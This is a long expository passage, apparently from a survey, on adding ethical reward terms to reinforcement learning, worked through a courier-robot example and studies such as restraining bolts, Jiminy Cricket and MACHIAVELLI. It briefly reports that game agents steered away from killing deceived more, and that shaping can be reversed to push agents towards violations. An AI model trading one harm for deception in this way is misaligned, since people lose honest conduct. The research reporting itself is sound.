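A language model acts by producing text, so a norm against lying would have to apply to that text. In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) train small models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, with guidance from a larger teacher model. They treat writing as an undiscounted MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one).

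Kwon and colleagues considered rewarding each token by the probability or Q-value that the teacher gives it, but decided against it because such terms may change the optimal policy. Instead, they use the change in the teacher's state value, V(s′) − V(s), which has the form of a potential difference. They want to keep the teacher from overriding the human preferences in the data. If the teacher's outputs were more honest than the data, a designer might want the teacher to override those preferences, and would need one of the rejected terms.

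The term Kwon and colleagues chose also depends on the action, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. It can therefore preserve the optimal policy only if its contributions cancel over the run. Summed over an answer, the term equals the teacher's value for the finished text minus its value for the prompt. Grześ's condition on final states requires the value for the finished text to be zero. If it were, the term would be the same for both answers to a prompt and would drop out of the comparison on which the small model trains. Kwon and colleagues report consistent improvements on several benchmarks, so the term presumably works because the final value is not zero, which the guarantee does not allow. A method's claim to preserve the optimal policy is therefore worth checking.

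### Which reward the method protects

An ethical term needs to influence the final policy, but corrected potential-based advice, PIES and ADOPS are all designed to remove that influence to protect the task from bad advice.

A designer who doesn't know that the training software applies one of these methods could easily conclude that a robot keeps trespassing because its penalty is too small. The designer would then naturally raise the ethical weight, but with any of these methods no weight would be enough. With PIES, the designer might miss the problem entirely if the tests ended before the advice had faded. The original conversion has the opposite defect, because a penalty can still change what the robot learns to do, although the method's inventors published a proof that it would not. A designer who relied on that proof would expect the robot to trespass, but it could stay on the street.

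The designer can use these methods and still keep the robot out by first adding the penalty to the task reward, so that the method treats the sum as the reward to protect. With a penalty of 5 in that sum, the garden is worth 4 and the street 7.29. Suppose the software also pays a novelty bonus of 6 for entering an unfamiliar garden. Without adjustment, the bonus would raise the garden's value to 10 and the robot would trespass. ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 3.29, keeping the garden's value just below 7.29, so the robot would take the street.

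## What changes when the term depends on history?

A penalty for entering the garden applies to every entry, even one the owner has agreed to. Her consent depends on what she said earlier, so it cannot be determined from the robot's position, parcel and next move. A reward is history-dependent if it depends on earlier events as well as on the current state, action and next state. An MDP cannot represent such a reward unless its state records the relevant events.

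### Consent, promises, repair and fairness

Suppose the robot can use one move at its starting corner to ask the owner for consent to enter, which she always gives. Entering without her consent brings a penalty of 2.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Enter without asking | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Ask, then enter | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |
| Take the street | 7.29 |

Asking first is best, but the robot can follow this policy only if it can tell at the corner whether it has already asked. If its state contains only its position, it must follow the same rule at the corner before and after asking. If it always asks there, it never leaves. If it chooses at random between asking and entering, it earns at most about 7.24, so its best policy without memory is to take the street. Penalising every entry, with or without consent, also makes the street the best choice, because asking first is then worth only 8.1 − 0.9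 × 2 = 6.3.

The penalty must exceed only 0.9 to make asking better than trespassing, about half the 1.71 needed when the street was the only alternative. But a penalty large enough to make the robot ask may be too small to make it accept a refusal. With a penalty of 1, a robot that expects the owner to agree nine times out of ten will ask her. If she says no, entering anyway is worth 8 and taking the street is worth 7.29, so the robot enters. With a penalty of 2, it takes the street after a refusal. The designer could also penalize entering after a refusal more than entering without asking, since ignoring an answer seems worse than not asking for one.

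Promises need a longer record. If the robot has promised to bring the neighbour her post by noon, the state must show the promise as outstanding until the robot delivers the post or the neighbour releases it from the promise. The designer can then apply the penalty if the promise is still outstanding at noon. A promise to bring the post "some time" is harder to handle, because the robot breaks it only if the run ends with the promise still outstanding.

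Some duties arise only after a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) calls them contrary-to-duty obligations and gives the example of a robot that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. The courier has such an obligation when it breaks a flowerpot and must tell the owner before leaving. If telling her takes one move, going straight from the garden to the door is worth 10 and telling her first is worth 9, so the penalty for leaving without telling her must exceed 1.

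An MDP can represent the duty to own up to a broken pot once the state records the breakage, because an optimal policy covers every state, including those that follow a violation. Learning the duty is harder, because a robot that always keeps out of the garden never breaks a pot there and gets no practice in owning up. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* handled the corresponding problem in testing by forcing the agent to make the wrong move and then checking whether the secondary obligation held from the resulting state.

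Fairness over time depends on how benefits add up. Suppose the robot serves two streets each morning, and the people on the second street wait longer. Neither order is unfair on a single day, but using the same order every day is. The state could record how many more times one street has come first, but this number can grow without limit, so a finite memory has to cap it. If the cap is three, a street that has come second ten days in a row counts as fully compensated after three days of coming first.

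### Memory states and reward machines

The usual remedy is to add a memory state, which records the relevant past events, to the state of the MDP. A reward machine does this systematically. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) define a reward machine as a finite set of memory states with two rules. One rule gives the next memory state after each event, and the other gives the reward for each change of memory state. The machine also has a starting state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irreversible failure.

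In the standard example of a reward machine, an agent in an office must go to the coffee machine and then to a desk. Its position at the desk doesn't show whether it has the coffee, so position alone cannot determine the reward. The reward machine moves from its first memory state to its second when the agent visits the coffee machine, and it gives a reward of 1 only if the agent reaches the desk while the reward machine is in the second state.

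For the courier, a designer could write the ethical term as follows, with the delivery reward added separately.

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Owner agrees | Agreed | 0 |
| Not asked | Owner refuses | Refused | 0 |
| Agreed | Robot enters | Agreed | 0 |
| Not asked or refused | Robot enters | Trespassed | −2 |
| Trespassed | Robot tells the owner | Told | 0 |
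| Trespassed | Robot reaches the door | Finished without telling | −1.5 |

The reward depends only on the current memory state and what happens next. Position and memory state together therefore form an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning or PPO can train on it unchanged. Everything said earlier about penalties and thresholds applies to this larger MDP. In this example, the duty to tell the owner also makes trespassing less attractive. The robot's best option after trespassing is to tell her, so trespassing is worth −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1 instead of 7.

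The machine depends on detecting events correctly. Parac and colleagues point out that sensors and AI models rarely do this perfectly, though most earlier methods assumed they did. Suppose the owner agrees half the time, and the robot hears every yes correctly but mistakes one refusal in ten for a yes. When it hears a yes, the chance that she refused is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. If somebody who knows her real answer applies the penalty of 2, the expected penalty for entering is 0.18, and the robot enters. Only a penalty above 18.8 would make it take the street after hearing a yes. If the penalty instead depends on what the robot hears, a misheard refusal never triggers it, so increasing the penalty would not help.

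Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each memory state instead of assuming that one is correct. It also learns the reward machine from noisy records of events, and learns a new one whenever a run probably doesn't fit the current machine. In their tests, it performed about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a neural network with its own learned memory. The learned machine reproduces the pattern of rewards and penalties in training, so it can recover a norm about consent only if they already depended on consent.

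### Restraining bolts

Writing such a table by hand is hard when there are many norms. A designer can instead state each norm as a formula and let a program build the automaton, the machine that tracks events. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) does this with linear temporal logic on finite runs (LTLf) and an extension of it. LTLf adds "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The consent norm becomes "the robot does not enter until the owner agrees, or it never enters".

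The paper's restraining bolt, named after the device that limits what a droid can do in *Star Wars*, is a separate module with its own sensors. It tracks the run's progress towards satisfying each formula, passes the automaton's state to the agent and adds a reward when the run satisfies a formula. The agent doesn't have to observe the features that the formulas mention.

One example is a robot waiter that must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot can locate people and items but cannot identify guests or keep track of what each has had. Without the bolt, it would learn to bring one item to the closest guest. With it, the robot learned in about a minute of simulation to serve two guests correctly. De Giacomo and colleagues also had agents clear the bricks in the video game *Breakout* from left to right, and the same bolt worked for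 an agent that could only bounce the ball and for one that could also shoot.

Such a norm can require a lot of memory. Each guest may have had a drink, a snack, both or neither, which makes 4 combinations for one guest, 16 for two and about a trillion for twenty. De Giacomo and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Their main theorem states that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automaton's state alone. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the bolt's other observations carry no further information about what will happen next, which is not true in general. If the guests change seats at every party, the bolt's sensors can show which table has a minor, but the automaton's state doesn't change until somebody gets a drink, so the robot can't know where not to take the beer. In the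 experiment, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn from location alone.

Rewarding compliance can also cause problems with prohibitions. The original bolt can give its reward after every move at which the run so far satisfies the formula. Suppose this reward is 1.2 for "never enter the garden". The street then returns 7.29 + 1.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 11.42, and the garden still returns 9. But if the robot may wait on the pavement, waiting forever returns 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12, so the robot does best by never delivering the parcel. De Giacomo and colleagues allow a formula to include the end of the run, so that the reward comes only once. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead, which gives the robot no reason to wait.

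### What temporal logic leaves out

De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the formulas, because the formulas may require something impossible and the bolt works only by adding rewards. They don't specify how large these rewards should be, but say that the bolt requires only the order of magnitude of the agent's other rewards. That isn't enough information for the courier, since penalties of 1 and 2 have the same order of magnitude but lead to different routes.

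In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld considers temporal logic ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suitable for legal and ethical norms, partly because these norms have exceptions. If the robot may enter the garden to help a child who has fallen into the pond, the designer has to add this exception to the formula, and then do the same for a fire and for a burst pipe. Neufeld instead uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a permission can override a prohibition without changing it. This logic also has rules for counting one thing as another, so that driving on the flower bed can count as entering the garden.

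Neufeld uses a theorem prover to check the agent's action against the rules, given the facts of the present state, and applies a penalty if the prover can prove that the action is forbidden. This penalty depends only on the present state and action, so the state would have to include the owner's consent. The method therefore still needs a memory state for norms about the past.

Contrary-to-duty obligations show another limit of a single formula. Take the norms "never enter the garden" and "if you enter the garden, eventually tell the owner". Joining them with "and" gives a formula equivalent to the first norm alone, because a run that never enters the garden satisfies the second norm trivially, and a run that enters violates the joint formula whatever the robot does next. A robot that has entered would therefore gain nothing by telling the owner. The designer has to penalize violations of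 each norm separately.

Neufeld and colleagues' normative restraining bolts work this way. Neufeld et al. (2026) describe them as a collection of violation conditions, written in LTLf, with numerical punishments. The case studies in the 2024 paper covered contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and norms about time, so LTLf can handle these cases if the designer divides the norms up suitably, but someone still has to choose the size of the punishments. In their Robohub summary, *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, the researchers acknowledge that they had tuned the punishments by trial and error, that changing the norms required retraining, and that nothing guaranteed that an optimal policy would minimise violations.

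Their next version, ordered normative restraining bolts, treats each norm as a separate objective, much as ethical embedding separates the ethical score from the task reward. Neufeld et al., in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, say this lets an algorithm choose the weights, allows some norms to take priority over others, accommodates changes in the norms and gives formal guarantees about minimising violations. A ranking would help when the courier must either wake the owner's baby or delay reporting the broken flowerpot, but the designer would still have to make the moral judgement about which norm ranks higher.

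### Potentials that depend on history

A history-dependent term can also be potential-based. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h is the list of states visited so far and h′ is the same list with the next state added. The shaping rewards cancel along a run as they do for state potentials, and each Q-value falls by Φ(h). The agent has already produced h when it chooses its next action, so the best action stays the same. If a memory state holds everything in the history that Φ uses, this is simply a state potential on the larger MDP. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* accordingly classes such potentials as static shaping.

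Okudo and Yamada's proof adds up the rewards of an endless run. In a run that ends, the term γᴺΦ(h_N) is left over, and it can easily differ between routes when the state includes a memory. For example, the state might record whether the robot has ever trespassed, and a record of trespassing might have a potential of −5.

| Potential at the end of the run | Shaping rewards through the garden | Return through the garden |
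|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 | −4.5, then +5 | 9 |
| Kept at −5 | −4.5, then +0.5 | 4.95 |

If the trainer resets the potential to zero at the door, as Grześ recommends, the robot gets the whole penalty back and trespasses. If the trainer keeps the potential, the refund is worth only 0.45 at the starting corner, which leaves a net penalty of 4.5 − 0.45 = 4.05. The robot then takes the street, which has a return of 7.29. A record with a potential below about −2.11 would be enough to make it choose the street.

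The remaining penalty, 0.81 × 5, is the leftover term. The formula is still a difference of potentials, but the term no longer preserves the optimal policy. It acts as an ordinary end-of-run penalty, like the one for the final state "delivered after trespassing". In a task without an end, the same record adds no net penalty in the long run, because small positive rewards on later moves cancel the penalty wherever the robot goes.

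An end-of-run penalty can also affect behaviour after a violation. With a potential of −15, the robot still chooses the street at the start. But if it enters the garden once by mistake, going to the door earns 10 + 0.9 × (−15) + 15 = 11.5, while waiting on the lawn earns 1.5 per move, worth 15 in total, so it stays there and never delivers the parcel. A plain penalty on entering doesn't have this effect, because the robot has already received it when it chooses what to do next.

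The leftover term can also work in the other direction. Okudo and Yamada asked people to name subgoals, states that an agent should pass through on the way to its goal, and set the potential to a constant η times the number of subgoals reached. The method learned faster than the alternatives in their three test domains. But the potential is highest at the end of a successful run, and their printed algorithm does not reset it. If η were 5 and someone named a corner on the courier's street as a subgoal, the street route would end with an extra 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28, bringing its return to 10.57. The robot would then keep off the lawn even though nobody had written a rule about the garden.

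### Potentials that change over time

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that policy invariance also holds when the potential changes during learning. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The value added when the agent arrives in a state must be the value subtracted when it leaves. The terms then cancel whatever caused the potential to change, given the usual condition on how runs end. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) report in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential cannot in general be replaced by different initial Q-values, as a fixed one can. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent loses the guarantee if it recalculates only one of the two terms when it reuses old experiences.

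For example, the owner might complain while the robot is on her lawn, and the designer might lower the garden's potential from −5 to −8 in response. If the software uses the old value for entering and the new one for leaving, the robot loses 4.5 and then gains 8, which is worth 7.2 at the starting corner. The garden route now returns 9 − 4.5 + 7.2 = 11.7, so the robot earns a net reward for crossing the garden because the designer made the potential stricter.

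A potential may also depend on a record that lasts for the whole of training. The same survey reports a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues that if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy's task return gets arbitrarily close to the best possible after enough training. A good-conduct record that can only rise, up to some maximum, has a potential of this kind. It may improve the courier's behaviour while the record can still rise, but it cannot keep the robot on the longer route permanently.

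### Paying everything back at the end

Many useful shaping terms depend on history without being potential-based. An example is the novelty bonus, or intrinsic motivation, which depends on what the agent has already seen. Forbes and colleagues developed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) to make such terms safe for the task. They start from a general condition for runs that end after N moves. The expected value of

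γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

must be the same for every action available at time t. Earlier methods made each part independent of the action. Forbes and colleagues observe that both parts may depend on the action as long as the dependence cancels.

PBIM leaves the extra reward Fₜ unchanged on every move except the last. On the last move it pays

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

which takes back all the earlier extra rewards, enlarged to make up for discounting. If the courier loses 5 for entering without consent, it gets 5/0.9 = 5.56 on reaching the door. This is worth 5 at the starting corner, so trespassing again returns 9 and beats asking first. A violation on the very last move brings no penalty at all, because the formula drops that move's extra reward.

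Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the extra rewards from time t onwards. The potential is −Uₜ before the end and −U₀/γᴺ at the end, so the expression in the general condition becomes Uₜ − U₀/γᵗ. The rewards from time t onwards cancel, leaving only the rewards the agent has already received. No action at time t can change these, so the optimal policy stays the same.

The proof assumes that the extra reward does not depend on later actions. A penalty for breaking a promise satisfies this condition if it is applied when the robot breaks the promise. Applying the penalty when the robot makes a promise it will later break would violate the condition.

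Forbes and colleagues also allow the extra reward to be subtracted before the run ends. Their generalised reward matching (GRM) requires that each extra reward be subtracted exactly once in total, and never before the agent receives it. In tests on two small grid tasks, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, PBIM and GRM kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and sometimes sped up learning. Both methods later did badly on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

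Offsetting the extra reward late makes it hard for an agent to learn that the reward is worthless in the long run. Forbes and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets a novelty bonus guide the agent for longer. An ethical penalty might likewise discourage trespassing for longer during training, but only until the robot learned to predict the offset. As with ADOPS, a penalty meant to last belongs in the task reward.

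### Moral rewards in repeated games

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue for combining explicit moral principles with learning from experience. Purely rule-based systems have trouble with unforeseen cases and conflicting rules, while systems that infer everything from data come without guarantees. One combination they discuss is training an agent on rewards derived from a moral theory.

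Their experiments used repeated social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For an agent meant to follow a duty, the moral reward is a penalty for defecting against a player who cooperated on the previous move, with no penalty if that player defected. The term therefore needs a memory state, but it only has to store the other player's last move.

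Suppose each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Against someone who always cooperates, defecting gains 1 per round, so a moral reward that penalizes defection by more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice. Against someone who copies the agent's last move, no penalty is needed, because with a discount factor of 0.9, constant cooperation returns 30, constant defection 13, and alternating between the two about 21.

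A memory of one move is too short to show who started a conflict. If the agent betrays a cooperator and the other player defects in reply, the state records only the other player's defection. The agent may then defect again without penalty, although it started the conflict and arguably ought to make amends. Two agents that keep defecting against each other never violate the norm. A rule that required the agent to accept one round of retaliation after a betrayal would be a contrary-to-duty obligation. To enforce it, the state would also have to record the agent's own earlier moves.

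Tennant and her co-authors later fine-tuned a language model with moral rewards on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The memory state in such a model can be a sentence in the prompt giving the other player's last move. They reported that the model could unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. This is some evidence that the model learned more than which word to produce in one game, though the games all have the same basic form. Tennant and colleagues list as one weakness of learned morality that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" on a model.

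## How well have ethical reward terms worked in experiments?

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) proposes deriving the ethical reward term from human behaviour and reports an early test of the idea. Its example is a shopping robot that could come across a lost child or a wet floor. The designer should not have to foresee every such situation, so the robot would learn how to respond from records of ordinary people's behaviour, including when they are not shopping.

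### A penalty that changes with the learner

Wu and Lin call their method ethics shaping. In each state s, it compares two probabilities for every action a. P_Q(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses a, given its current Q-values. P_H(a|s) is an estimate of the probability that a person would, and it rises with the number of people in the data who did. The ethical term for taking action a is

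- −cₙD, if P_Q(a|s) > P_H(a|s) and P_H(a|s) is below a small threshold τₙ
- +cₚD, if P_Q(a|s) < P_H(a|s) and P_H(a|s) is above a high threshold τₚ
- 0 otherwise

The ethical weights are cₙ and cₚ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state, Σ P_Q ln(P_Q/P_H). D is zero when the policies agree and grows as they differ more. The agent loses reward for actions people almost never take and gains reward for actions they nearly always take.

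Because D depends on the agent's policy, the reward changes as the agent learns. Suppose that 2% of people at the courier's corner enter the garden, a share below τₙ. If each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its Q-value, the robot's values of 9 and 7.29 give it an 85% chance of entering, and D is 2.89. With cₙ = 1 and no bonus for the street, the first penalty is well above the 1.71 gap between the routes' values. But as the robot's estimate for the garden falls, its policy moves closer to the human one and D shrinks. The penalty settles at about 1.49, which leaves the garden's estimate 0.22 higher than the street's, so a robot that always takes the route with the highest estimate keeps trespassing. For the street's estimate to be higher, cₙ would have to exceed 1.34.

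D compares whole policies, so its size doesn't depend on how bad an action is. The method also treats anything people rarely do as wrong. For example, a repair robot may have good reason to walk into a boiler room, even though few people do. Wu and Lin reduce this problem by asking for data from people with many different goals, and they limit the method to ethical choices that don't depend on the agent's own goal.

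"A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents" tests ethics shaping on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 for reaching it and −1 for every other move. Sixteen babies lie on the floor, and five of them are crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet, but the task reward ignores both effects. On average over 1,000 runs, agents with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and comforted more than agents without it, and they learned to reach the milk about as quickly.

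This was an easy test because good behaviour doesn't necessarily require extra steps. The milk is 18 moves away, nine horizontally and nine vertically, so the robot has 48,620 equally short routes to it. If one of them avoids every quiet baby, even a tiny penalty is enough to make the robot prefer it.

The other two tasks take place on a five-lane road, where a car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In one, wounded cats lie in some of the lanes. Agents with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In the other, the car has to pick up elderly people with dementia who are stuck in the traffic. Changing lanes to reach them reduces the task reward, and the shaped agents rescued more people but earned slightly less.

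Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour in these experiments with programs instead of collecting it from real people. The programs followed ethical rules, such as avoiding quiet babies with a probability of 0.95, and Wu and Lin then counted how often the agents broke the same rules. The experiments show that the method can recover a rule from behaviour that follows it, but they don't show that records of real people would contain the right rules.

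### Moral labels in text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands, to get more morally varied situations than a grid offers. Over six months, students marked every morally relevant event in the games' more than 400,000 lines of source code. They rated each harmful act from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. When two annotators independently labelled the same 42 scenes, their ratings matched 95% of the time.

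The baseline agent, CALM, uses a small language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. It learns from the games' points, but 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs are immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two corrections. One adds a reward term of −0.5 for every immoral action. The other, policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts 10 from the Q-value of every immoral action when the agent chooses. They tested each correction with the students' labels and with a classifier, which is a language model trained on short moral examples. The classifier takes only the text of the command as input. The immorality score in the table is the sum of the degrees of all acts that harm others in one episode.

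| Agent | Immorality | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward term, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward term, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the classifier, the reward term cut immorality by 31% and policy shaping cut it by 39%. The paper's text gives 64% for policy shaping, but its tables give 39%. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half the improvement from policy shaping.

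With the students' labels, the difference between the methods is much larger, 60% against 96%, probably because the corrections differ in size. CALM chooses commands with probabilities proportional to e raised to their Q-values. Subtracting 10 from a command's value divides its odds by about 22,000, whereas a penalty of 0.5, once the agent has learned it, divides them by only 1.65. Between two otherwise equally good commands, the agent with the penalty would still choose the immoral one 38% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues report only this one size of penalty, so their experiment tests the size of the correction as much as the method.

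The source of the moral judgements mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the classifier with the students' labels improved both methods, and each gain was larger than the gain from keeping the classifier and switching from the reward term to policy shaping. The classifier got only 63.4% of the answers right on a hard test of moral common sense.

Neither correction slowed the agents' progress much, but the agents earned less than 4% of the available points. The human experts committed many immoral acts on the way to finishing the games, so an agent good enough to finish might have to give up far more points to behave well.

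### Planning around a norm

Policy shaping can prevent a violation before the agent has committed it. An agent learns from a reward penalty only after incurring it or learning from similar cases. In the text adventures, agents with policy shaping accordingly behaved less immorally than CALM throughout training. However, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward term can take into account an action's consequences, which sometimes determine whether it was wrong.

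Policy shaping can also interfere with planning. In the example of the depot whose lane leads only to the garden, suppose the robot can turn back in the lane. Trained without an ethical term, it has learned values of 8.1 for the lane and 6.56 for the street. The designer then subtracts 10 from the value of entering the garden whenever the robot chooses an action. The lane's learned value stays the same, so the robot still takes the lane. At the end of the lane, entering the garden scores 9 − 10 = −1 and returning to the depot scores 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the robot returns. It keeps repeating this trip and never delivers the parcel.

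A penalty of 5 in the reward avoids this loop, because training also lowers the value of the lane. Entering the garden is then worth 4, so the robot's best option from the lane is to go back and take the street. That makes the lane worth 5.3, less than the 6.56 for taking the street straight away. Policy shaping during training can also avoid the loop, if the robot updates its estimates from the actions it actually takes.

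### Steering an agent after training

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels mark ethical violations, attempts to gain power and harm to other characters. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested policy shaping on already trained agents in ten of the games. They describe the labels they used as the combined judgements of experts, but also mention crowdworkers' annotations.

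They trained a classifier for each kind of violation on other games, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. The shaped agent chooses action a with probability

π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_ethical(a)

P_RL comes from the trained agent, and P_ethical favours actions that the classifier rates as unlikely to be violations. The trained agent has full control at α = 0 and none at α = 1. In the table, points are a percentage of those available in each game, and violations are scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

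| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on game points | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Harm penalty on Q-values during training | 27.7 | 105.7 |
| Shaped after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Shaped after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Choosing by the true labels | 13.1 | 82.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method leads to better ethical behaviour than Pan and colleagues' harm penalty. But with α = 0.5, their agent keeps only about a fifth of the points that training added over random play. With the harm penalty, the agent keeps almost nine tenths and commits only slightly more violations.

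The totals understate what the new method can do, since each shaped agent was steered away from only one kind of violation. With α = 1, steering against killing reduced it to 50% of the random level, and steering against deception reduced that to 65%. But the two aims can conflict. Agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because lying was often the milder alternative in the games.

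Mixing probabilities also leaves some of the original behaviour in place. If the trained courier enters the garden 85% of the time and the ethical policy 2% of the time, an equal mixture enters 43% of the time. Only an α close to 1 would reliably keep the courier out.

An operator can change α without retraining the agent, and can also reverse the method to steer the agent towards violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues did this to agents trained with the harm penalty, killing and deception rose almost to the levels of agents trained only on points. They present this as useful flexibility, for example when the original training enforced the wrong norm, but it also makes the safeguard depend on whoever runs the agent.

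None of the agents in this study had an ethical reward term, because the harm penalty acts on Q-values rather than on the reward. The study shows how well the alternatives work, but comparing them directly with ethical reward terms requires other studies.

### A reward term on growing networks

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. Their agent defends a simulated network against an attacker. The task reward does not account for certain servers that are important for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. These goals are operational rather than moral, but the designer faces the same problem of a task reward that leaves out something important.

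The reward-term agents were trained with PPO and received a bonus of λ for each action that helped protect a chosen goal. The policy-shaping agent was trained on the task reward alone, and its policy was then mixed with one that favours protective actions. A formula, not a human, determined which actions were protective, and the alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent chose one. The table gives the scores for the largest bonus tested, λ = 3, against an attacker that targets the neglected servers.

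| Computers in the network | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

An agent trained without the bonus scored 0 on every network. Policy shaping scored about 0.5 with α = 0.5 and 1.00 with α = 1 at every network size. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare for the agent to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. A larger bonus might have worked.

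The score of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks because the protective policy and the alignment score use the same assessment of actions. Results are more mixed on a separate measure, damage to the servers. On the largest network, the agent with the confidentiality bonus had an alignment score of only 0.06, but damage was 0.35, compared with 0.61 without a bonus and 0.31 with policy shaping at α = 1. The bonus prevented most of the damage that policy shaping prevented, through actions that the alignment score mostly didn't count. The availability bonus did fail on this network, leaving damage at 0.61, while policy shaping reduced it to 0.08.

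On the smallest network, a bonus of 1.5 and a mixture with α = 0.5 achieved equal alignment, with a confidentiality score of 0.53. The bonus lowered the task reward from −588 to −658, about a sixth of the drop to −991 under the mixture. An agent that learns the task and the extra goal together can look for actions that serve both.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried switching to the protective policy only after an attack had hit one of the servers, so the agent always responded a step late. This gave a score of 0.52 and a task reward of −970 on the smallest network, barely better than the constant mixture.

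### Taking the numbers from a model

Designers often find the size of a penalty by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite published rewards for self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000. They propose taking the numbers from models that specialists already use, and tested the idea on three drone tasks with Q-learning:

- A drone drops aid in a disaster area. A statistical model predicts deaths, people affected and financial damage in each square, and the reward is higher where the product of the three is larger.
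- A drone crosses a game reserve. A model of predator and prey populations estimates how much it disturbs them.
- A drone carries a defibrillator to a patient. A formula gives the chance of survival after t minutes as 0.549 × t^(−0.584), which falls from 37% at two minutes to 24% at four.

For comparison, one programmer set five rewards by hand for each task, adjusting the numbers after each trial. Every reward was run on five 20 × 20 grids.

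The result was clearest in the reserve, where agents trained with the population model disturbed no wildlife on any grid, while the hand-set agents often did. In the disaster area, the model-trained agent relieved more total damage than the hand-set average on four of five grids, but some hand-set agents did better. In the defibrillator task, the model-trained agent only matched the best hand-set agents. The most effective hand-set penalty there was −1 for every square, which already favours the shortest path, so using more precise survival figures made little difference.

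Rigley and colleagues scored the agents largely with the same models that had supplied the reward, which favored the agents trained on those models. The researchers also compared the models with the average of the programmer's five attempts, although a designer would normally keep the best one.

Using a model doesn't remove every arbitrary number. Rigley and colleagues chose the reward for reaching the destination, 50, by hand. As printed, the constants in the disaster formula multiply to more than three trillion, so the 50 would have almost no effect unless the researchers rescaled something. A designer would still have to find a suitable ethical weight before adding such a model to a delivery reward.

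### Rewarding moral reasoning

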